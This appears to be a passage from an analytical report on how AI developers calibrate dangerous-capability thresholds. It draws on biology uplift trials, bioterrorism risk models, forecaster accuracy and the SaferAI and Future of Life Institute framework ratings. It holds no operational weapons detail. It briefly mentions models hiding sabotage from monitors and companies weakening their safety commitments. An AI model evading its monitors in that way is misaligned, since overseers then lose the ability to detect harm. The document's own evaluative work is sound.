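*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial tested whether AI models help people with very little laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 volunteers, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

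The volunteers worked by themselves for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

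Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

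The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with the models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the trial's five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

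One of the models was Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's own trial, people using it had written weapons plans that scored about two and a half times as high as the control group's. Both results can be right, because one trial measured written plans and the other measured work with living cells. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports an even larger effect outside the laboratory. Novices working on computer-based biology problems were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone, and the 95% interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. A company's verdict on a model may therefore depend on whether it tests people at a desk or in a laboratory, much as the school district's top cut score depended on the method.

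The usual explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. If so, a company could reasonably tolerate more written help before calling a model dangerous. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation against the volunteers' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, 56 people with AI models had apparently asked for the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve finished, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so manual skill appears to have been less of an obstacle than the lower figure suggests.

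Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. But the models gave a lot of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), their colleagues at the research organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills anyway. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model.

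The trial's models are well over a year old. GPT-5, the newest important one, arrived when the volunteers had about two weeks left. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the models of 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer but much smaller trial run by the AI company Reflection. Novices used either Reflection's Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus, but did no laboratory work. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Those problems make the result uncertain and don't support a finding of no help. Comparing two models also can't show how much either one helps people compared with using no model.

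### Reading the trial against a threshold

Hong and colleagues' result is evidence about whether the models of mid-2025 had reached a threshold, but it is much weaker evidence about where the threshold belongs. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI models, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. A company that had set its threshold at 10 extra points could treat those models as below it, but with a threshold of one extra point it would have learned almost nothing about whether they had reached it.

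Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, that companies should think beforehand about which results would make them apply safeguards, and have the safeguards ready by then. He also points out that the trial covers only one threat, a novice learning laboratory work. Trials of expert teams designing new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no established protocol to judge novel research against.

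The trial does help establish what people can do unaided, which is one part of setting a threshold. Specialists used to disagree widely about this, and phrases like "significantly help" are hard to apply without knowing it. A trial could also change the reasoning behind a threshold. For example, if ordinary teams succeeded without rare experts, Anthropic would lose its main reason for wording its novel-weapons threshold as it does.

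### From extra skill to extra deaths

To decide how much help is too much, a company needs to know how much harm the help would cause. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes one of the most complete attempts at this calculation. It concerns a single threat, an individual or very small group who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti estimates six quantities:

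1. how many people have a given level of training
2. what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
3. what share of those the authorities would catch or stop
4. what share would try in a given year
5. how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
6. how many people the epidemic would kill

He then supposes that AI models pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, they enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, a panel of experts judges that attack plans written with the models' help are satisfactory. On his central estimates, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% a year to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed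 the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI help and 8,000 with it.

These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range around the 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that such ranges are hard to narrow because nobody can be confident in the total without being very confident in every part. If six factors are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 15. Righetti's upper bound is 22 times his central estimate, and his lower bound is about a twelfth of it.

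A company could still use a calculation like this to work backwards from its risk tolerance to a threshold. Suppose it would accept at most 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, and that deaths rise in proportion to the share of graduates who gain the skill. The threshold would then be a rise of one percentage point in that share using Righetti's estimates, or two points using his reviewers'. Both are far below the 10 points in his scenario and would be hard to detect in a trial. Researchers would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise from the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues' control group achieved, compared with about 160 for a 10-point rise. A company with a low risk tolerance would therefore have to rely on other evidence, or act well before a trial gave a clear result.

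Righetti argues that his scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's definition is based on the size of a disaster, while Righetti calculates a yearly average. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, his central estimate, would meet the definition however unlikely it was.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both written the main wording of their thresholds for novices before Righetti published this work, so they did not get the thresholds from it. He links to a 2024 post in which OpenAI conceded that turning test results into a calibrated risk threshold is difficult. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold is closest to his approach because it refers to additional expected harm, but the company does not quantify that harm.

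### How well experts estimate

Most of the numbers in a risk model come from people's judgement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) piloted one way to collect such judgements for cyberattacks in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They showed specialists tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a public hacking test. For each task, the specialists estimated how likely attackers with a model able to solve it would be to complete a step of an attack, such as writing malicious software. The result is a scale that converts a test score into a chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same kind of panel of specialists to estimate every quantity in a risk model, on the grounds that the links between ability and risk are too complex to calculate directly.

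Specialists who estimate the danger this way are using something close to Angoff's method. They imagine an attacker instead of a borderline candidate and assign a probability to each step of the attack. They may be independent of the company, which is an advantage over its own staff, but they have no more experience of such an attack than anyone else. Their estimates are outside opinions about the danger, and someone still has to check them against what happens.

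Hong and colleagues' trial made such a check possible. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of volunteers who would finish all three core tasks. The median predictions were as follows:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
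|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, whom a company would probably pick to advise on a biological threshold, gave the least accurate estimates. There were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups could be partly chance, but another plausible reason is that people who have done a task for years tend to forget how hard it was to learn. Exam boards try to correct for this by showing their judges how real candidates performed. Until this trial, companies had little comparable data to show their advisers.

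Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what the trial implied about the risk of disaster. They defined a disaster as a disease outbreak in 2028 that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills at least 100,000 or does $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the people using AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each additional percentage point of success raised the estimate by about 0.02 percentage points between 5% and 25%, and by 0.024 between 25% and 50%.

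That is nearly a straight line, though three points are too few to establish its shape. The forecasters evidently don't expect the danger to jump suddenly at any level of skill, so Glass's objection to pass marks applies here too. A company could use the forecasters' figures to compare the risks of a 10% and a 20% threshold, but it would still have to choose between them.

### What recorded misuse can add

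The historical record is nearly useless for calibrating a threshold for biological attacks because, as Righetti notes, such attacks have been very rare. If the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15%, the chance of ten years without one is 98.5%. If AI models have raised the yearly chance to 1.0%, the chance of ten years without one is still 90.4%, so a decade without such an epidemic barely helps to tell the two rates apart. It would take about 350 years without one to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

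Attempts to misuse AI are more common than catastrophes, particularly in cybersecurity, and Anthropic and other companies publish reports on the misuse they catch. These reports can show whether the attackers in a threat model exist and which steps they want help with. If most of the attackers in these reports were skilled groups using AI to work faster, for example, a threshold based on help for beginners would focus on the wrong group.

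The cases can't show how capable a model has to be before it becomes too dangerous. A company sees only the people it catches, and it sees them using a model that already has safeguards. It doesn't know how many others gave up, went undetected or used a competitor's model. A rise in cases could mean that attackers have found the model more useful or that the company has become better at spotting them.

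### Whether agreement between companies counts

When several companies adopt similar thresholds, each can point to the others as support. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The threats they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

The match is closest in biology. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum compared the thresholds of its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found slight variations on one idea, that a model is dangerous if it gives people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other resources do in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat. The Forum describes this as an emerging consensus.

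The Forum also advises companies to combine several kinds of test, because a single result is seldom conclusive. It recommends concentrating on the bottlenecks in making a weapon, including acquiring materials, designing the weapon and releasing it, and cautions that information alone may not get someone past the practical obstacles. It recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide on further assessments or safeguards, and admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

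The companies agree more about what to worry about than about where to set the limit. The Forum acknowledges that all the thresholds rely on words like "significant", which leave each developer to judge how much help counts. The companies also use different baselines, so two that accept the Forum's summary in full could still reach different verdicts on the same model.

The companies also did not set their thresholds independently. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. OpenAI based its criteria for choosing risks partly on Meta's, and the Forum's consensus came from discussions among its members and biosafety specialists. The Forum also helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

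Agreement between the companies is much weaker evidence when their judgements share origins. Under a standard formula, n correlated opinions are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two. If the nine companies' judgements had a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to 9 ÷ 7.4, or about 1.2, independent opinions. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be low after so much borrowing.

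Some companies also adjust to what their competitors do. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how company policies did this in mid-2025. OpenAI could relax its required safeguards if another company released a similarly capable system without comparable protections, provided it confirmed that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledged the change. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Microsoft, like Meta, included competitors' models in the baseline for judging its own. The Forum warns that such comparisons can cause "risk creep", in which many small increases add up even though no single model crosses a threshold. If companies loosened their rules together, their policies would still agree with one another.

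Public authorities provide a more independent comparison, but only for the size of a disaster. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is on a similar scale. This gives some support to OpenAI's choice of which disasters to worry about, but it doesn't support its choice of how much help a model may give a novice.

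### Testing the steps when nobody can test the disaster

A fundamental objection remains, which is that no external criterion exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. A company may get no warning that its threshold is too high until the disaster happens, and it may never find out if the threshold is too low. The Forum accepts that developers, unlike older industries with historical precedents, have only limited evidence about how extreme harm would come about.

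Researchers can test the steps that lead to a disaster without waiting for one to happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence about a few of the steps in a biological attack. If a later trial found that AI models had removed the obstacles in the laboratory, a company would have grounds for tightening a threshold set on the assumption that those obstacles remained, even if no one had attempted an attack.

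Engineers could estimate how often a valve fails because they had records of valves failing, and a valve can't change its behavior to cause an accident another way. Jackson and colleagues consider the nuclear methods a poor fit for AI without major changes, because those methods rely on people being able to list the possible failures in advance. Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, even though the EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods.

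Researchers also can't test every step. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so their study doesn't show how many volunteers could have set up a laboratory and carried out a whole project. No ethical trial can measure what share of people would want to start an epidemic. In Righetti's calculation, that share is well under one in a million, and doubling it would double the expected deaths, just as doubling the number of people with the skill would.

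The reply works best for cybersecurity, where testers can let a model attack real software under controlled conditions and observe nearly the whole sequence. For biological weapons, they can observe some of the steps, using harmless substitutes. For misaligned AI systems, the steps themselves are unclear. The Forum calls the risks from autonomous behaviour entirely novel and says there is no established way to assess them. A company can measure how well a model hides sabotage from its monitors, but it has no past catastrophe from which to judge how much of that ability is too much.

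## Published ratings of the frameworks

Outside groups began grading safety frameworks, or proposing ways to grade them, within about a year of the first framework. None of these groups uses Kane's three kinds of evidence, but some of their criteria concern the same questions.

In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric that grades frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, using 21 indicators. They suggested applying it through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read each other's reasons and grade again, much as an Angoff panel does. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scored companies on their safety work as a whole, including their frameworks.

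### SaferAI's 780 scores

The most detailed rating comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which shares an author, Siméon Campos, with the study. That framework adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company following it would first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then model how harm could come about, and use the model to derive two sets of thresholds, one for signs of danger and one for how well the safeguards must work.

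The criteria fall into four groups that count equally. Each score is 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 50% means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps. A company that writes "we may" gets less credit than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, a second scored the fourth, governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

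| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% | 41% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% | 38% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% | 27% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% | 28% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% | 23% | 11% |
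| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% | 5% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% | 14% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% | 12% | 7% |

The median overall score is 18%. These figures come from the tables in the revised study and differ slightly from the first version's summary, where Anthropic scored 35%.

SaferAI sets no pass mark and describes its criteria as aspirational, so a score of 34% is not a failing grade. For a more realistic comparison, Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that covers thresholds.

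They suggest that the low ceiling on threshold scores may be due to a lack of good methods. On governance, the best practices would earn 75% but the median company scores 20%, which looks more like a failure to adopt methods that other industries have used for decades.

### The criteria closest to justification

Two of SaferAI's criteria, whether a company describes its thresholds in words and whether it puts numbers on them, correspond to Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a cut score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% on the first. Google DeepMind scored 25% because it had a single critical level for most risks, with nothing below it. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on the second, typically because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. Stelling and colleagues singled out OpenAI's threshold of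 a fivefold speed-up in AI research.

A high score on these two criteria shows that a company has stated its thresholds clearly, not that the thresholds are in the right place. Google DeepMind has since added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies. The extra tier would presumably raise the company's score and may give it earlier warning, but it doesn't justify where either tier begins.

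SaferAI has one criterion directly about procedural evidence, which credits companies that consult the public or regulators when deciding how much risk to accept. Nearly all the companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind got 10% for drawing on research and information from industry forums. A companion criterion, on external evidence, credits companies that justify any departure from the levels of risk that other industries accept. Scores on it were just as low. A lack of innovation doesn't seem to explain either result, since a company needs no new science to ask a regulator's opinion or to explain why it accepts more risk than an airline does.

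Another criterion comes close to Kane's requirement that a standard be reasonable for the decision it serves. To score well, a company has to use a risk model to show that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the danger below the level it tolerates. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and six companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind earned its score by giving reasons for the security it recommends at each level. For example, it argued that a thief who stole a model able to speed up AI research could use it to build still more powerful models. That is a good reason to guard such a model closely, but it doesn't explain how much faster research has to become before that level of security applies.

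SaferAI also checks whether outsiders validate a company's risk models. Anthropic stood out because it expected its security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, but this covered the theft of models, not its main risks such as biological weapons. Such validation would provide external evidence if the outsiders made their own estimate of the danger and it came out close to the company's. If they only read the company's reasoning and found it sensible, they would add to the procedural evidence.

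The published ratings cover internal evidence least. The nearest criterion is whether outsiders repeat a company's evaluations, on which Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25%. The Future of Life Institute's score sheet *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025) lists an earlier wording of all 15 criteria in the group that covers thresholds. None concerns how much qualified people disagree about where a threshold belongs, how large a test's error is near the threshold, or whether the same model would get the same verdict twice. The criteria also omit the qualifications of the people who set the threshold and the record they kept. A company could ask 15 independent specialists where a threshold belongs, publish the spread of their answers, and earn hardly any credit for it.

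The sheet also gives the weight of each criterion. Risk analysis and evaluation makes up 25% of the overall score. Setting a risk tolerance is 35% of that, and the process for setting it is 20% of the risk tolerance score, or 1.75% of the total (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20). The criterion that links thresholds to risk models counts for 3.25% (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20). These two criteria for justifying thresholds add up to 5%, so a company with no justification could still score 95% if it did everything else perfectly. The two criteria for stating thresholds in words and numbers add up to nearly as much, 4.4%. SaferAI may have changed some weights since, although the old ones still reproduce its later subtotals for risk tolerance.

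SaferAI designed the study to cover all of risk management, so none of this is a fault in it. But as a result, readers can learn very little from a company's overall score about how well the company has justified its thresholds.

### How a rewrite lowered a score

Google DeepMind replaced its framework while SaferAI was still scoring, and Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions. The old version defined the threshold for automated AI research partly by a number, such as a doubling of the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024. The new one, published in September 2025, refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two cyber thresholds into one shared definition. The weapons threshold used to mention scientific protocols and self-replicating agents, and now refers to help "in reference scenarios".

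SaferAI marked the company down for these changes, and the new wording is certainly harder to apply. A tester could have measured whether research had doubled in speed, but "historical rates" could refer to any period. Google DeepMind may still have had a reason for dropping the number. If it had concluded that danger begins at a threefold increase, or that nobody can measure the rate well enough, it was right to remove the number. SaferAI's criteria would have rewarded a figure of two, three or ten equally. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may drop a commitment because it found the original poorly calibrated. They object that outsiders can't tell this from a retreat when the company publishes no explanation, and they contrast Google DeepMind with Anthropic, which explained its 2026 rewrite at length.

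The rewrite also removed some procedural evidence. The old framework named three internal councils that might review the company's decisions. The new one refers to an "appropriate governance function", so readers no longer know which body to hold responsible.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven specialists in AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence collected up to 3 June and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area, then averaged across areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. xAI,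 DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades for safety frameworks alone were somewhat higher. This table compares them with the grades in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Main framework changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | No |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes |
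| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| xAI | D+ | D | No |

The Future of Life Institute, much like SaferAI, concluded that companies rarely express their thresholds in numbers, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones" and wants OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its framework has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

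Meta's grade rose after it published a new framework in April 2026. For two of its three cyber outcomes, Meta now uses scores on simpler hacking challenges to decide whether a model needs testing on a harder set, much as an exam board uses a cut score. It gives no comparable figures for chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but found its treatment of those weapons inadequate.

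The institute's demand that companies tie thresholds to risk matters more for justification than its demand that they express them in numbers. Anthropic's uplift mark for Claude Opus 4 was 2.8, but outsiders still can't tell why it chose that number. To tie a threshold to risk, a company would have to do a calculation like Righetti's, in which the upper estimate of deaths was about 250 times the lower one. A company that did this honestly might publish a wide range instead of a single figure. Numbers also make a promise enforceable, even when they are arbitrary, as a speed limit can be.

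The reviewers also worried that reaching a threshold might no longer have consequences. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B-. The panel may have given more weight to the new version's detail and its provisions for outside review, both of which reviewers praised. Or one critic may have given a low grade and been outvoted. Readers can't tell which, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

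Other assessments from this period don't give scores. GovAI discussed Anthropic's rewrite, and METR compared what the policies contain. METR also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, but those reviews concern particular conclusions about risk, not the framework as a whole.

### How far the raters agree

If raters want companies to show that their verdicts are repeatable, it is fair to ask the raters for the same evidence. SaferAI's reviewers went over the scores until disagreements were "minimal", but the account of their method gives no figure for how often they disagreed beforehand. The reviewers also started from a colleague's score instead of assigning their own. People tend to move towards a number they have already seen, so an exam board would want reviewers to score independently in the first round.

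Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a second team of raters would differ from the first on one criterion in five, by 25 points in either direction at random, and that all 65 criteria count equally. The standard error would then be about 1.4 points for a company's overall score and about 2 points for the gap between two companies. Anthropic's 26-point lead over Cohere would be far larger than that error, but its one-point lead over OpenAI could easily be due to the choice of raters.

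Random disagreements partly cancel out over 65 criteria, but a general change in strictness does not. The July 2025 score sheet can be used to check for such a change because it rates five of the same companies using the earlier wording of the criteria.

| Company | Thresholds stated in words, July 2025 | Same, revised study | Thresholds linked to risk models, July 2025 | Same, revised study | All of risk analysis and evaluation, July 2025 | Same, revised study |
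|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 34% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 90% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 31% | 21% |
| Meta | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 36% | 27% |

Google DeepMind's new framework explains at least part of its fall. OpenAI's framework had not changed since April 2025, so if the July raters used the version then in force, the same text scored 40 points lower on the first criterion in the later study. Anthropic's score on that criterion also fell, from 90% to 50%, though its policy had not changed since May. The criteria may have become stricter. At least one required a company to cover "most" risks in July and "all" risks in the later study. A reader who compared the two sets of scores without checking the wording could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had weakened its thresholds.

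OpenAI's score on another group of criteria rose from 27% in July, as recorded in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), to 32% in the revised study, so the raters did not become harsher across the board. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed so that later scores can show real progress. They also publish the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can find exactly where they disagree. This meets much of what Zieky and Perie ask of exam boards.

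A reader might dispute one score, which concerns the risks a company leaves out. Stelling and colleagues write that OpenAI lists its criteria for including a risk but does not explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them. OpenAI did say it dropped persuasion because persuasion doesn't fit the definition of severe harm. A reader could reasonably accept that as an explanation or find it too brief to count as one.

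Two frameworks stayed the same between the Index's last two editions, which allows a small test of its consistency. OpenAI's kept its C+, and xAI's fell from D+ to D. A one-step difference is fairly consistent for a panel that gained a member and has no fixed weights. The grades also reflect more than the frameworks themselves. Alibaba has not published one, but its grade in this area rose from F to D-, partly because reviewers credited it for having dedicated safety teams.

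Small differences in scoring can change the overall letter grades. On the American scale that the institute uses, a C+ begins at 2.3 points and a D- at 0.7. OpenAI's average fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July, which lowered its grade from C+ to C, although a passage in the institute's text still lists it as a C+. If five reviewers graded each area, one reviewer lowering one grade by one step would reduce the overall average by 0.01, so three such changes would account for the whole drop. xAI failed by 0.05 points and would have passed if its average in any one of the six areas had been one step higher.

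The institute could publish the spread of grades in each area without revealing who gave which grade. Readers would then know whether a C means the seven graders broadly agreed or were split between B and D. The profession's standards require exam boards to report more than the average of their judges' ratings.

### Whether the ratings match anything else

METR's findings give some external support to SaferAI's scores. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, all except those of NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere. The same three companies have the lowest SaferAI scores for risk analysis and evaluation, which would have a 1 in 220 chance of happening if the order were random. The match isn't surprising, because both organisations read the same documents, but it suggests that SaferAI's scores reflect whether a policy has thresholds. It doesn't show whether the scores also reflect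 how good the thresholds are.

Agreement between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters. The institute's own reviewers gave the grades, but the institute built this part of its Index on SaferAI's criteria and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. Their shared conclusion that companies need more numerical thresholds therefore should not count as two separate findings.

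The raters disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind should rank higher. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the commitments in the frameworks, while the others also gave credit for work such as safety research. Meta wrote more about how it models threats and what it will monitor after release, and Google DeepMind hedged more of its commitments.

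That explanation is reasonable, but SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind is also sensitive to the weights. Meta leads by one point on risk identification, six on risk analysis and three on governance, and trails by seven on risk treatment. With equal weights, it leads by three quarters of a point overall. If risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves, counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by about as much. The order of the top two also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI because of its governance score, but OpenAI is seven points ahead on the criteria that cover thresholds. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which company sets its thresholds best.

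### The raters' own interests

SaferAI helped G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework and then ranked it third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses its role in a footnote to the study. The result could be fair, since a company advised by specialists in risk management ought to produce a better document. But an adviser who also does the scoring knows what the criteria reward. G42 did best on governance, where the criteria credit formal structures such as a risk committee and outside audits. On risk analysis and evaluation it scored 18%, one point above the median, so SaferAI's help did not produce unusually well-justified thresholds, even by SaferAI's own criteria. A simple remedy would be for someone outside SaferAI to score G42.

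The Future of Life Institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it has its own views about AI. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both count towards the grade for sharing information, and so affect the overall letter grade that newspapers report. They don't affect the grade for frameworks or the reviewers' conclusions about thresholds.

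Ratings also go out of date quickly, so no published grade can replace a judgement of the current thresholds. SaferAI's study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 and has revised several times since. Some of the credit it gave no longer applies. For example, Anthropic scored 50% for promising to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but it has since narrowed that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026. The institute's reviewers graded version 3.2, which was in force from late April, but Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons while the evidence was still being gathered.

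### What a high score would leave open

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge their method's most important limit, which is that it scores whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. In their example, a company scores well for defining its thresholds clearly but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company could also score well for promising an outside audit and then hire auditors who know too little. SaferAI would need access to internal documents and test data to detect either problem.

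SaferAI's ratings also rely on what companies write, without checking whether they do it. A careful company will score badly if its document lacks detail, and a company that writes down promises it doesn't keep will score well. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results normally appear. Exam boards have a similar problem when they judge a licensing system from its rule book, but they can also see who passed. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. This might mean that the leaders have something to learn, but Stelling and colleagues point out that ambitious promises might also be easier to make for a company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model soon.

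Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A company that plans to keep building more capable models until one crosses a threshold is relying on having thought of the dangers that matter, on its tests revealing them in time, and on its safeguards working by then. If it were 80% sure of each, and the three were independent, it could be only 51% sure of all three.

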